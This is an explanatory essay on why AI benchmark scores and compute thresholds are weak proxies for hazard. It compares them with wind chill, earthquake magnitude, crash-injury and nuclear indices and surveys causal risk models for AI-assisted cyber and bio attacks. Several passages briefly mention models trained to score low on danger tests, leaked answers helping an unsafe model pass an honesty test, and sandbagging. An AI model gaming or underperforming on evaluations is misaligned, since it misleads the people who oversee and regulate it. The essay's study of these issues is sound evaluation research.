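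Contamination may also reach the hidden rules that a grading program checks. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for writing a four-part harmony, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the grader used, although nobody had told it them. A music textbook might suggest similar ranges, so one example proves little. But while solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3, which is harder to put down to general knowledge. (An AI judge identified these cases.)

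Contamination doesn't necessarily change how models rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect large distortions, since a model deliberately trained on one of the tests fell 17 places on the paraphrased questions.

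They conclude that contamination is mostly shared across models, so it raises scores without changing the ranking. Their evidence that the ranking is stable is stronger than their evidence that scores rise together, because the typical model showed no more sign of memorising than the clean comparison model. The models they tested are also old, from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found signs of contamination in newer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all filled in hidden parts of existing benchmark questions more often than hidden parts of newly written ones.

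Safety rules mostly use fixed thresholds, so a shared rise in scores could change which models cross them even if the models' ranking stayed the same. Leaked answers cause false alarms on a test of dangerous knowledge by making models look more dangerous than they are, but they can help an unsafe model pass a test where a high score counts as safe, such as a test of honesty.

Difficulty does not dependably protect benchmark questions from leaking. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard questions written by specialists are less likely to leak, so an ageing benchmark's useful information is concentrated in its hardest questions. But ERNIE reproduced 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions written by specialists.

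Keeping a test private prevents most accidental leaks, because the questions never appear on the public web. Testers still have to send the questions to the model, though, and whoever runs it could store them. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that keep no data. Privacy also doesn't stop developers from training on similar questions, or prevent models from reaching the maximum score.

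Secrecy can also hide problems with the test itself. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a maths benchmark with hidden questions. Its maker, Epoch AI, did not disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced its results on it. Epoch later found errors in some of the questions. Outsiders could have spotted these errors sooner if the questions had been public.

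### The hazard changes while the number stays the same

The hazard can rise while the published score stays the same if somebody gives a model better tools or more time than its testers did. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its network simulations, 40 times the limit on its short tasks. It thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. An attacker can also keep rerunning an agent that usually fails until it gets in, which takes more computation but doesn't change the model or its benchmark score.

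Training compute has the same weakness, because a developer's total for a finished model doesn't rise when users run it for longer. In an influential 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker argued that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and fine-tuning can add skills with less than 1% of the original training compute.

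Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", further weakens the link between what a model can do and the size of its own training run (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). By the 6 × N × D rule, a student with 30 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about one twenty-eighth of the EU's threshold, even if the teacher was far above it. A regulator could also count the computation that produced the teacher's outputs, but a third party training a student on them might not know how much that was.

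Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as simple but imprecise. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them one tool among many and suggest studying whether regulators could also use effective compute or the number of users. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous capabilities can miss failures nobody has thought of, while compute is a measurable input that larger models need. It proposes using capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

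This reply works for a filter that is easy to apply and revise. It works less well for models below the threshold, which may get no further scrutiny. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more computation to run such a model could make it as powerful as those above the threshold. The effect has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computation. Counting this computation toward the threshold would be awkward, because a model's total would then depend on how each customer used it.

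*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found none that imposes duties based on the computation used to run a model. It suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. That hundredfold reduction is illustrative and would vary greatly by task. Even a tenfold reduction would leave many models below a threshold despite having the capabilities it was meant to catch.

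Fixed thresholds also catch more models each year as developers buy more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Many of them will probably be well behind the frontier by then. Regulators could spend more time on fairly ordinary models while missing small ones trained on the outputs of the most capable models. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the small, capable ones.

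## How have other fields replaced their safety indices?

Engineers and forecasters used numerical proxies for danger long before AI benchmarks existed, and some of those proxies failed in similar ways. Weather services and seismologists replaced theirs with calculations of the underlying physical process. Car-safety regulators have kept an index that leaves out a known cause of brain injury. The American nuclear regulator has also kept its proxy, but can show how it relates to deaths.

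### Wind chill

In the Antarctic winter of 1941, Paul Siple and Charles Passel timed how long water took to freeze in a small plastic cylinder on the roof of an expedition building. From the freezing time, the air temperature and the cylinder's surface area, they calculated how fast it lost heat at different wind speeds. Osczevski (1995), in *The Basis of Wind Chill*, gives the formula they published in 1945:

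index = (10.45 + 10√V − V) × (33 − T)

Here V is the wind speed in metres per second, T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius, and 33°C is the skin temperature they assumed. They also asked volunteers and field parties how cold they felt, and labelled the scale to match the answers. A value of 1,200 meant "Bitterly Cold", and exposed flesh would freeze at 1,400.

The index matched experience well, though critics soon pointed out that it had little scientific basis. Osczevski explained the match by putting a heated model of a head in a wind tunnel. Wind affected heat loss from the face much as it would from a cylinder the size of Siple and Passel's, so their cylinder happened to be nearly the right size. He then used his own mathematical model to calculate cheek temperature in different weather, and the results tracked the index almost exactly (R² above 0.99). That mostly shows that two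 formulas agree, but the model also put the skin below 0°C in every case of frostbite in a set of Antarctic records.

In a field study in Saskatoon, 70 people had recorded how cold they felt each morning over two winters, and their sensations did not correspond to consistent values of the wind chill index. Osczevski suspects the wind readings are the reason, because weather stations measure wind 10 metres above the ground and the fraction of that wind speed that reaches a person's face varies.

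The index was much better for ranking weather than for measuring heat loss. The cylinder's wall should have been three to five times as thick to insulate the water as well as flesh insulates a cheek, so the index came out several times larger than the real heat loss. Siple later recommended using his values "just as numbers", but weather services converted them into equivalent temperatures, the temperatures at which calm air would cool the cylinder equally fast. The US National Weather Service adopted a chart of these temperatures in 1973, although the index had been criticized as early as 1952 (Bluestein and Osczevski, *The Basis for the New Wind Chill Temperature Chart*).

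For the replacement, Bluestein and Osczevski calculated heat loss from a face. Heat flows from the body through the cheek, then into the air by convection and radiation:

Q = (38 − T) / (R + 1/(c + r))

Q is the heat loss per square metre, 38°C is the body temperature of someone walking, R is the cheek's resistance to heat flow, and c and r measure how readily the skin loses heat by convection and radiation. The wind chill temperature is the air temperature at which the same skin would lose the same amount of heat in nearly still air.

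They measured R on 12 volunteers, who walked on a treadmill in a cold chamber for 90 minutes at a time. They used the 95th percentile to protect people at greater risk of frostbite. With only 12 people, the 95th percentile is close to the most extreme result, so the estimate is rough.

The calculation has to run several times, because c and r depend on the skin temperature it is trying to find. This overwhelmed forecasters' computers, according to Nelson, Tew and colleagues, in *Review of the Federal Interagency Process Used to Select the New Wind*. The researchers therefore ran the model more than 800 times and fitted a simpler formula to the results:

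wind chill = 13.12 + 0.6215T − 11.37V^0.16 + 0.3965TV^0.16

In this formula, V is in kilometres per hour, measured at the standard height of 10 metres. The official formula is a proxy for the physical model, but anyone can check how closely the two agree.

At −15°C in a 30 km/h wind, Siple and Passel's index is about 1,490, which the old charts converted to −35°C. The old American formula in Fahrenheit, which MIT's *Wind Chill* prints beside the new one, gives about −34°C. The new formula gives −26°C. The old and new methods nearly agree in light wind and diverge as the wind strengthens.

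| Wind at an air temperature of −15°C | Old equivalent temperature | New wind chill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | −20°C | −21°C |
| 30 km/h | −35°C | −26°C |
| 60 km/h | −42°C | −30°C |

An exaggerated warning can lead people to underestimate a later danger. Nelson and colleagues report that overstating the cold fooled people into thinking they could withstand lower temperatures than they could. Someone who had coped with an advertised −35°C that was really −26°C might dress too lightly on a calm day when the temperature was −35°C.

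Even the new wind chill index is not enough to determine the risk of frostbite, because skin can freeze sooner in stronger wind at the same wind chill. The chart therefore also marks conditions in which frostbite may occur within 30 minutes.

The switch to a new wind chill index came 56 years after Siple and Passel published the original and 28 years after the Weather Service adopted it. Once American and Canadian agencies formed a joint group in autumn 2000, the switch took about a year. The group needed to know how well cheeks conduct heat, which it could measure with a dozen volunteers and which doesn't change from one winter to the next. AI hazard has no such constant, because models, safeguards and users all change.

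### Earthquake size

Charles Richter wanted to rate earthquakes by their energy at the source, regardless of how much any particular town shook. Richter (1935), in *An instrumental earthquake magnitude scale*, proposed the word "magnitude" for this rating but defined it by the trace on one kind of instrument. According to *The Richter scale*, a magnitude 3 earthquake moves the trace of a Wood-Anderson seismometer 100 km away by 1 mm, and each further point means a trace ten times larger. The US Geological Survey's guide *Moment magnitude, Richter scale* says the scale used fairly rapid vibrations recorded at nearby stations in southern California.

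Richter's local magnitude stops rising at about 7. A later scale for distant earthquakes uses slower surface waves and stops at about 8.3. *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979) explains that for a large enough earthquake, these measurements reflect only how small parts of the fault break. A giant earthquake breaks far more of the fault, but most of the difference appears in very slow waves that the older scales don't use. These scales saturate like a benchmark that every leading model passes, but they have no marked maximum to show when it has happened.

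Their replacement starts from the seismic moment, which describes what happened at the fault:

M₀ = rigidity of the rock × area of fault that broke × average slip

They convert it to a magnitude with

M = ⅔ log₁₀ M₀ − 10.7

where M₀ is in dyne-centimetres. Suppose a fault 500 km long and 200 km deep along its slope slips by 10 metres, in rock with a rigidity of 4 × 10^11 dynes per square centimetre. Then M₀ is 4 × 10^29 and the magnitude is 9.0. Doubling the slip would add 0.2, however large the earthquake already was.

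The constants in the formula connect the new scale to the old ones. In 1977, Kanamori's *The energy release in great earthquakes* estimated the energy an earthquake radiates as roughly M₀ / 20,000. Substituting this into the existing formula relating energy to the older magnitudes, log E = 1.5M + 11.8, gives log M₀ = 1.5M + 16.1, which rearranges to the new scale. The new scale therefore broadly agrees with local magnitude from 3 to 7 and with surface-wave magnitude from 5 to 7½, so seismologists could keep using their old records of ordinary earthquakes.

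The scales differ most for the largest earthquakes, which matter most. *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977* gives the 1960 Chilean earthquake a surface-wave magnitude of 8.5. Its moment magnitude is 9.5, which means about 32 times as much energy. On the moment scale, the 1906 San Francisco earthquake drops from a little over 8 to 7.7. The two earthquakes had looked fairly similar, but their energies differ by a factor of about 500.

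The change came 44 years after Richter's paper, partly because researchers didn't understand the waves from large earthquakes well enough until the early 1970s. Even after a better measure was published, people kept using the old kind for urgent decisions.

On 11 March 2011, Japan's forecasters had about three minutes to issue a tsunami warning. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster caused by the 2011 Great East* (2013) explains that they used a magnitude calculated from the strongest shaking, because moment magnitude takes around 15 minutes to calculate. Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues write in *JMA's Tsunami Warning Improvement Plan* that the fast method "inherently saturates at around 8". It gave 7.9, which looked right because the forecasters had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region.

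The true magnitude was 9.0, which meant the earthquake released about 45 times the energy first estimated. The first warning predicted waves of 3 metres in Iwate Prefecture, but the agency's surveyors later found traces of waves up to 16 metres high in Ofunato, a city in the prefecture. Forecasters could not calculate the moment magnitude at first because the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the seismometers they needed. They raised the warning 28 minutes after the earthquake, using data from a buoy that had recorded the sea rising.

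Around 20,000 people died or went missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency says the low forecast may have led some people to think the sea walls would hold, and may have delayed their evacuation. Nobody knows how many of them a better first warning would have saved.

The agency kept the fast magnitude in the system it introduced in 2013, but added checks for saturation, such as measuring slower waves and the size of the area that shook strongly. One of these methods, applied to the 2011 records, reaches a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds. The agency chose its methods knowing what had happened in 2011, so the next giant earthquake will be a fairer test. If the checks suggest the magnitude is too low, forecasters assume the largest earthquake considered possible in the area. They describe the expected wave as "Huge" and don't give a height until they have better data. The agency also installed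 80 seismometers that can record such strong shaking.

Seismologists had two advantages that AI evaluators lack. They could determine an earthquake's true size afterwards, so they knew how wrong the quick estimate had been. Earthquakes also don't shift their energy into slower waves in response to how they are measured, whereas a developer can train a model to score low on a danger test.

### Head injury in car crashes

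Crash regulators have had good reasons to supplement their main index for decades, but they still rely on it. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit dropped the heads of cadavers onto hard surfaces and recorded the accelerations that cracked the skull. They took fracture as a sign that the blow would also have caused concussion. Later engineers turned the results into the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted in the early 1970s:

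HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration of the head's centre of gravity between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. Under the current American standard, engineers use the interval of up to 15 milliseconds that gives the largest result. The limit for a dummy of an average-sized man is 700, which corresponds to a steady 74 g for the full 15 milliseconds. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the result by almost six.

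The HIC formula includes only straight-line acceleration, so a head spinning violently around its own centre of gravity would have an HIC of zero. The Oxford physicist A. H. S. Holbourn had argued in 1943 that rotation was the main danger to the brain, because brain tissue resists compression but tears easily when its layers slide past each other. Experiments on primates in the early 1980s showed that rotating the head fast enough could cause coma and widespread nerve fibre damage without a blow to the skull.

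NHTSA researchers published a rotational measure, the Brain Injury Criterion, in 2013. It divides the head's peak speed of rotation about each of three axes by a critical value, then combines the results. In 2015, the agency proposed using it alongside HIC in its safety ratings for new cars, but the mandatory crash standard still uses HIC.

One reason is that keeping HIC low protects against skull fractures, which still kill people, so a rotational measure would have to supplement HIC. Another is that American law requires vehicle standards to be practicable and objective. To limit rotation, a regulator has to specify a dummy, sensors, a repeatable test and a pass-fail threshold.

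That number is hard to choose. Researchers can't injure volunteers, so the critical values came from computer models of the brain and from animal injuries scaled up to human size. A limit that is too strict could lead manufacturers to make expensive changes that save few people. The agency was cautious for these reasons, but a zero score still isn't reassuring for a crash in which the head mainly rotates.

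Car manufacturers design airbags and interiors to score low on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which makes this case closer to AI than the wind chill and earthquake cases are. But it still differs from AI because human skulls don't change between model years, a crash dummy can't detect a test and behave better during it, and investigators can compare the ratings with injuries in thousands of real crashes.

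### Core damage in nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two numerical health goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death, and nuclear operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. At American death rates of the time, these limits were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

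Such deaths are far too rare to count, so the NRC uses core damage frequency as a surrogate. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. The target for existing plants is one per 10,000 reactor-years.

Analysts calculate core damage frequency with a model of how accidents happen, a method that the government's Reactor Safety Study introduced on a large scale in 1975. They list events that could start an accident, then work through the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could follow. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail one time in 1,000, and the staff then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. That sequence would damage the core 5 times in a million years (0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1). Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences to get the core damage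 frequency.

A second calculation connects core damage to the health goals. In a 2007 study, the NRC's staff took a pessimistic figure of 4 in 1,000 for the chance that a severe accident would give a nearby resident a fatal cancer. Multiplying by the target frequency gives

1/10,000 × 4/1,000 = 4 in 10 million

per year, which is a fifth of the cancer limit. For sudden deaths, they used the frequency of large releases of radiation that happen before people can evacuate. With a target of 1 in 100,000 and a 3% chance of death after such a release, the risk is 3 in 10 million, again below the limit.

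The NRC can reasonably keep its proxy because it knows which assumptions make a low core damage frequency imply a low risk of death, and therefore when the number needs replacing. If a new plant had a weaker containment building, more radiation would escape after core damage, and the same frequency would no longer imply that the plant met the goal. The model also shows which failures contribute most, so engineers can lower the number by fixing the plant. A benchmark score alone provides neither kind of information.

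The accident record can't confirm the estimates very precisely. Large American power reactors have had one major core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the target rate, the chance of at least one such accident by now would be about 39%, so the record is consistent with the target but also with a rate several times higher.

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 exposed other limits. Three reactors at one site suffered core damage, but the usual calculation treats each reactor separately. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, which a safety goal based on radiation deaths doesn't cover. Some new designs use liquid fuel, so "core damage" has no clear meaning for them. In 2020, the NRC accepted a method for such designs that directly estimates the frequency and radiation dose of each type of accident. The NRC could replace one intermediate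 quantity and keep the rest of the model.

The comparison with AI is weakest where people cause harm on purpose. Analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but an attacker can look for another method after engineers block the first. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. For AI, deliberate misuse is one of the main risks a regulator wants to estimate.

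### What prompted replacement and what delayed it

Published criticism alone did not bring change quickly in any of these fields. Wind chill's critics waited nearly 50 years, and Holbourn's argument about rotation is older than HIC. The weather services acted once they had a workable alternative that used the temperature and wind readings they already collected, and a group with the authority to adopt it. The group had wanted to include sunshine, but accepted a model without it to be ready for the winter. Forecasters in Japan had known about saturation for decades, but didn't add the checks until a disaster made them do so.

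The proxies also stayed in use because they worked most of the time. Most earthquakes are well below magnitude 7, and most winter days have moderate wind, so people using the old scales rarely saw them fail. AI evaluators face extreme cases constantly, because each new frontier model is stronger than any they have used to check their benchmarks.

The need for speed was another obstacle, and a legitimate one, because an accurate magnitude an hour after an earthquake comes too late to help someone on the beach. The Japanese forecasters could keep using a fast but flawed estimate because they learned to detect when it might be wrong and had a cautious assumption ready for those cases. Car regulators had time but lacked agreement on where to set the new limit, and better models of the brain don't automatically produce that agreement.

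Two replacements and two surviving proxies are too few to show how long such changes usually take, but they do show how much these fields gained from stable physical laws. For the 2001 wind chill chart, Bluestein and Osczevski took their convection equations from a 1976 textbook, and the equations were still accurate. By contrast, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 AI models was already a doubtful guide to newer models within a year.

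## What would a causal model of the hazard look like?

Researchers can build a causal risk model by listing the steps between an AI model's capabilities and a harm, and estimating how likely each step is. They can do this even though AI has no stable physical laws like those behind the wind chill chart. A causal risk model works like the accident models used to estimate core damage frequency, except that most of its probabilities come from expert judgement, because nobody has decades of records on AI-assisted attacks.

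### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has published one of the more detailed methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent a kind of risk. In cyber offence, the types of attacker, target and attack make 560 combinations, so the modellers keep mostly the common and plausible ones where AI is likely to matter.
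2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate each part for attackers who don't use AI, from historical rates and incident reports.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do, which are usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if the attackers had a model with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine all the estimates in a simulation.

For deliberate attacks, the parts fit together as

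expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

A successful attack usually takes several steps. If the attacker has to complete all of them, modellers multiply the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps worked. If either of two independent methods would be enough, and they work with probabilities A and B, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B).

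Smaller steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a defence would help most. But attackers may take a route that isn't in the model. And if experts picture different routes when they estimate neighbouring steps, the combined result may not describe any attack that could happen.

Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. The simulation draws a value for every part from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times across the panel. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's estimates together instead of mixing them with an optimist's. A company could then say, for example, that it is 90% confident that a model scoring above some level would lead to over $1 billion of damage a year.

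The equation also covers tools that let criminals attack more companies without making them more skilled, because attempts per attacker is a separate term.

### What experts made of a Cybench score

The fifth step is the hardest, and an earlier SaferAI study shows what it involves. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about criminals who trick their way into a large company's systems, install malware, and steal data or money. The experts estimated only the malware step, starting from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure professional forecasters had produced for another study.

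The organisers described five Cybench tasks, ranging from one that took the fastest human team 7 minutes to one that took 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task their AI model could solve. The estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025 and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

To see how this affects the expected loss, suppose that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, half of which gain access. Suppose also that working malware leads to a theft 40% of the time, and that each theft costs $2 million. Only the malware figures in this table come from the study.

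| AI available to the criminals | Malware step succeeds | Whole attack succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $100 million |
| Models of early 2025 | 30–35% | 6–7% | $120–140 million |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40–65% | 8–13% | $160–260 million |

The loss is 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline with the early-2025 models, and 1.6 to 2.6 times with the stronger model. These ratios would be the same with any other invented figures, as long as AI changed only the malware step. AI would probably change other things too, since easier malware might attract more criminals.

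These numbers come from a very small panel. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of those couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misread the question, which left five sets of estimates for the later tasks.

Those five disagreed sharply. The organisers had split the panel into two discussion groups. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both said 33%. The average was 48%, which none of them gave. The gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 points before the discussion to 25 points after it.

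The first group thought that a model that solves hard puzzles would help many criminals a lot, because their technical skill is limited. The second thought the help would be small, because puzzles are isolated problems and real malware development is messy. Both groups had the same test results, and a more precise Cybench score would not have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and they recommend tests that resemble the real task more closely, such as uplift studies.

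Claude Opus 4.6 has also nearly saturated Cybench, so this mapping would give a more capable successor about the same estimate. SaferAI's method calls for unsaturated indicators, which means finding a harder benchmark and consulting the experts again each time models saturate the current one.

### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected loss. Models able to solve the hardest selected tasks raised it further.

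Amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the late-2025 models. This is plausible, because language models write convincing emails. But the researchers acknowledge that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate for this scenario must come mostly from general knowledge about AI rather than from the benchmark score.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, which were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest looks like an artefact of the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the simulation calculates the average as

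average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented case, the most likely damage is $2 million, the range is $1 million to $20 million, and the average is $4.8 million. If someone keeps the same best guess but lowers the top of the range to $4 million, the average falls to $2.2 million. The estimators in these scenarios often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, so the expected loss could fall even if nobody thought a typical attack would do less damage.

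For eight of the nine scenarios, those estimators were five different security experts played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one human expert reviewed the results. Human experts estimated the other scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. It required 50 estimates from each, with a range and a reason for every one.

In the scenario both groups estimated, the AI panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Overall, the increase in risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large as the AI panel's. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, so the totals for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

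SaferAI also checked whether its AI estimators gave sensible estimates. The estimators could partly predict from a Cybench task's description how long it had taken people. Their estimates generally rose with task difficulty, and moved in the right direction when the researchers made the attacker more skilled or the defences stronger. They also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. But in the nine-scenario study they sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which makes no sense if the model being assessed can also do all the easier ones.

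*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for such AI panels, which are cheap, repeatable and able to produce thousands of estimates. It reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the panels' estimates and actual benchmark results. This does test the panels against known answers, but predicting benchmark scores is a different skill from predicting what criminals will do with a model.

Human experts made odd mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should generally be less certain and so give wider ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

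The nine models also leave out part of what makes a deployment hazardous, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders don't improve their own tools in response. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Without it, two versions of an AI system with very different safeguards would get the same estimate. Murray and colleagues are clearly right to advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

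### From laboratory uplift to deaths

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has published a biological risk model that starts from a laboratory trial instead of a benchmark. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considers epidemics caused by attackers working alone or in groups of up to five. He asks how the risk would change if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them draw up a satisfactory attack plan.

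His model has six parts:

- how many people have a given level of training;
- how many of them could make the virus;
- how many the authorities would stop;
- how many would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to start an epidemic;
- how many people an epidemic would kill.

He estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records then gave their own estimates.

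| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, current baseline | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| Righetti, with the AI capabilities | 1.0% | 14,000 |
| Reviewers, current baseline | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| Reviewers, with the AI capabilities | 0.6% | 8,000 |

Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with the AI capabilities runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median, but a government weighing the cost of safeguards would want the average, which a few very bad possibilities pull well above the median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, a skewed shape common in such models, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000.

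Because Righetti publishes his inputs, readers can see which ones matter. For example, he assumes that people without a doctorate in laboratory biology become twice as likely to attempt an attack once AI makes success easier. No benchmark or laboratory trial measures willingness to attack. Based on the central figures in his table, removing this assumption would lower the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic by over 40%.

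The laboratory input is easier to check. Righetti's scenario needs a 10-point rise, and Active Site's trial results were compatible with a rise of at most 7 points. So mid-2025 models probably hadn't reached his threshold, at least for beginners working on harmless substitute tasks, though newer models might have.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* estimated the final probability more directly, by asking 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

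That fivefold increase is close to Righetti's roughly sevenfold one, although the two studies define the epidemic differently. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped run Righetti's survey, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. A direct forecast is quicker to collect than a six-part model, but if two experts disagree, their forecasts don't show whether they differ about the science or about how many people would want to attack.

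Righetti has since worked on a cyber model with John Halstead. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers attackers who use AI to develop data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. It notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with rough bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the nuclear accident models, to AI. They begin with what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. Murray and colleagues give their suggested formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario:

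P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these probabilities were 50%, 1% and 10%, the scenario would have a 0.05% chance of happening. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of probability and harm rather than such exact figures, and combine likelihood with severity in a table of ten risk levels.

Bands better reflect how little anyone knows, but they can hide real improvements. If a band covers a tenfold range, a safeguard that halves the chance of misuse may leave the scenario in the same band, so a company deciding whether to pay for it would see no benefit. Murray and colleagues also think that such a systematic search for hazards could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

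### Does this only move the proxy?

Most of these models still use test results as inputs, so a sceptic could reasonably say that they put the old proxy inside a longer calculation. All of them also rely on judgement to turn capabilities into risk. In the Cybench study, the same result led some experts to more than double their estimate of the chance of success and others to raise theirs by a third.

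A longer calculation can also accumulate more error. If ten estimates are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all ten are too low, it will be wrong by a factor of about 1,000. Such shared errors are a real possibility because weak elicitation or sandbagging, for example, would tend to lower every estimate that relies on the model's score. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once someone includes it in the model.

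The argument for causal models is that a simple threshold relies on the same judgements without stating them. A company that restricts any model scoring above 50% on a hacking test has judged how dangerous that score is. If it wrote down its estimates of the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do, a bank with better data could correct them. Researchers could also replace the weakest guess with a measurement and keep the rest of the causal model.

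SaferAI tested whether reviewers catch mistakes by giving a cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately false. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was one reviewer, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

The defence works better for comparisons within a causal model than for the model's estimate of total risk. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend money on blocking phishing or on detecting malware. An error in the number of attackers affects both options equally, so the comparison may still be sound. But the same error makes the total wrong, and the company would need the total to show that its risk is below a legal limit. Causal models are good for deciding what to test next and which defences to strengthen, but they are not yet good enough to clear an AI model for release.

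### Have any of the forecasts come true?

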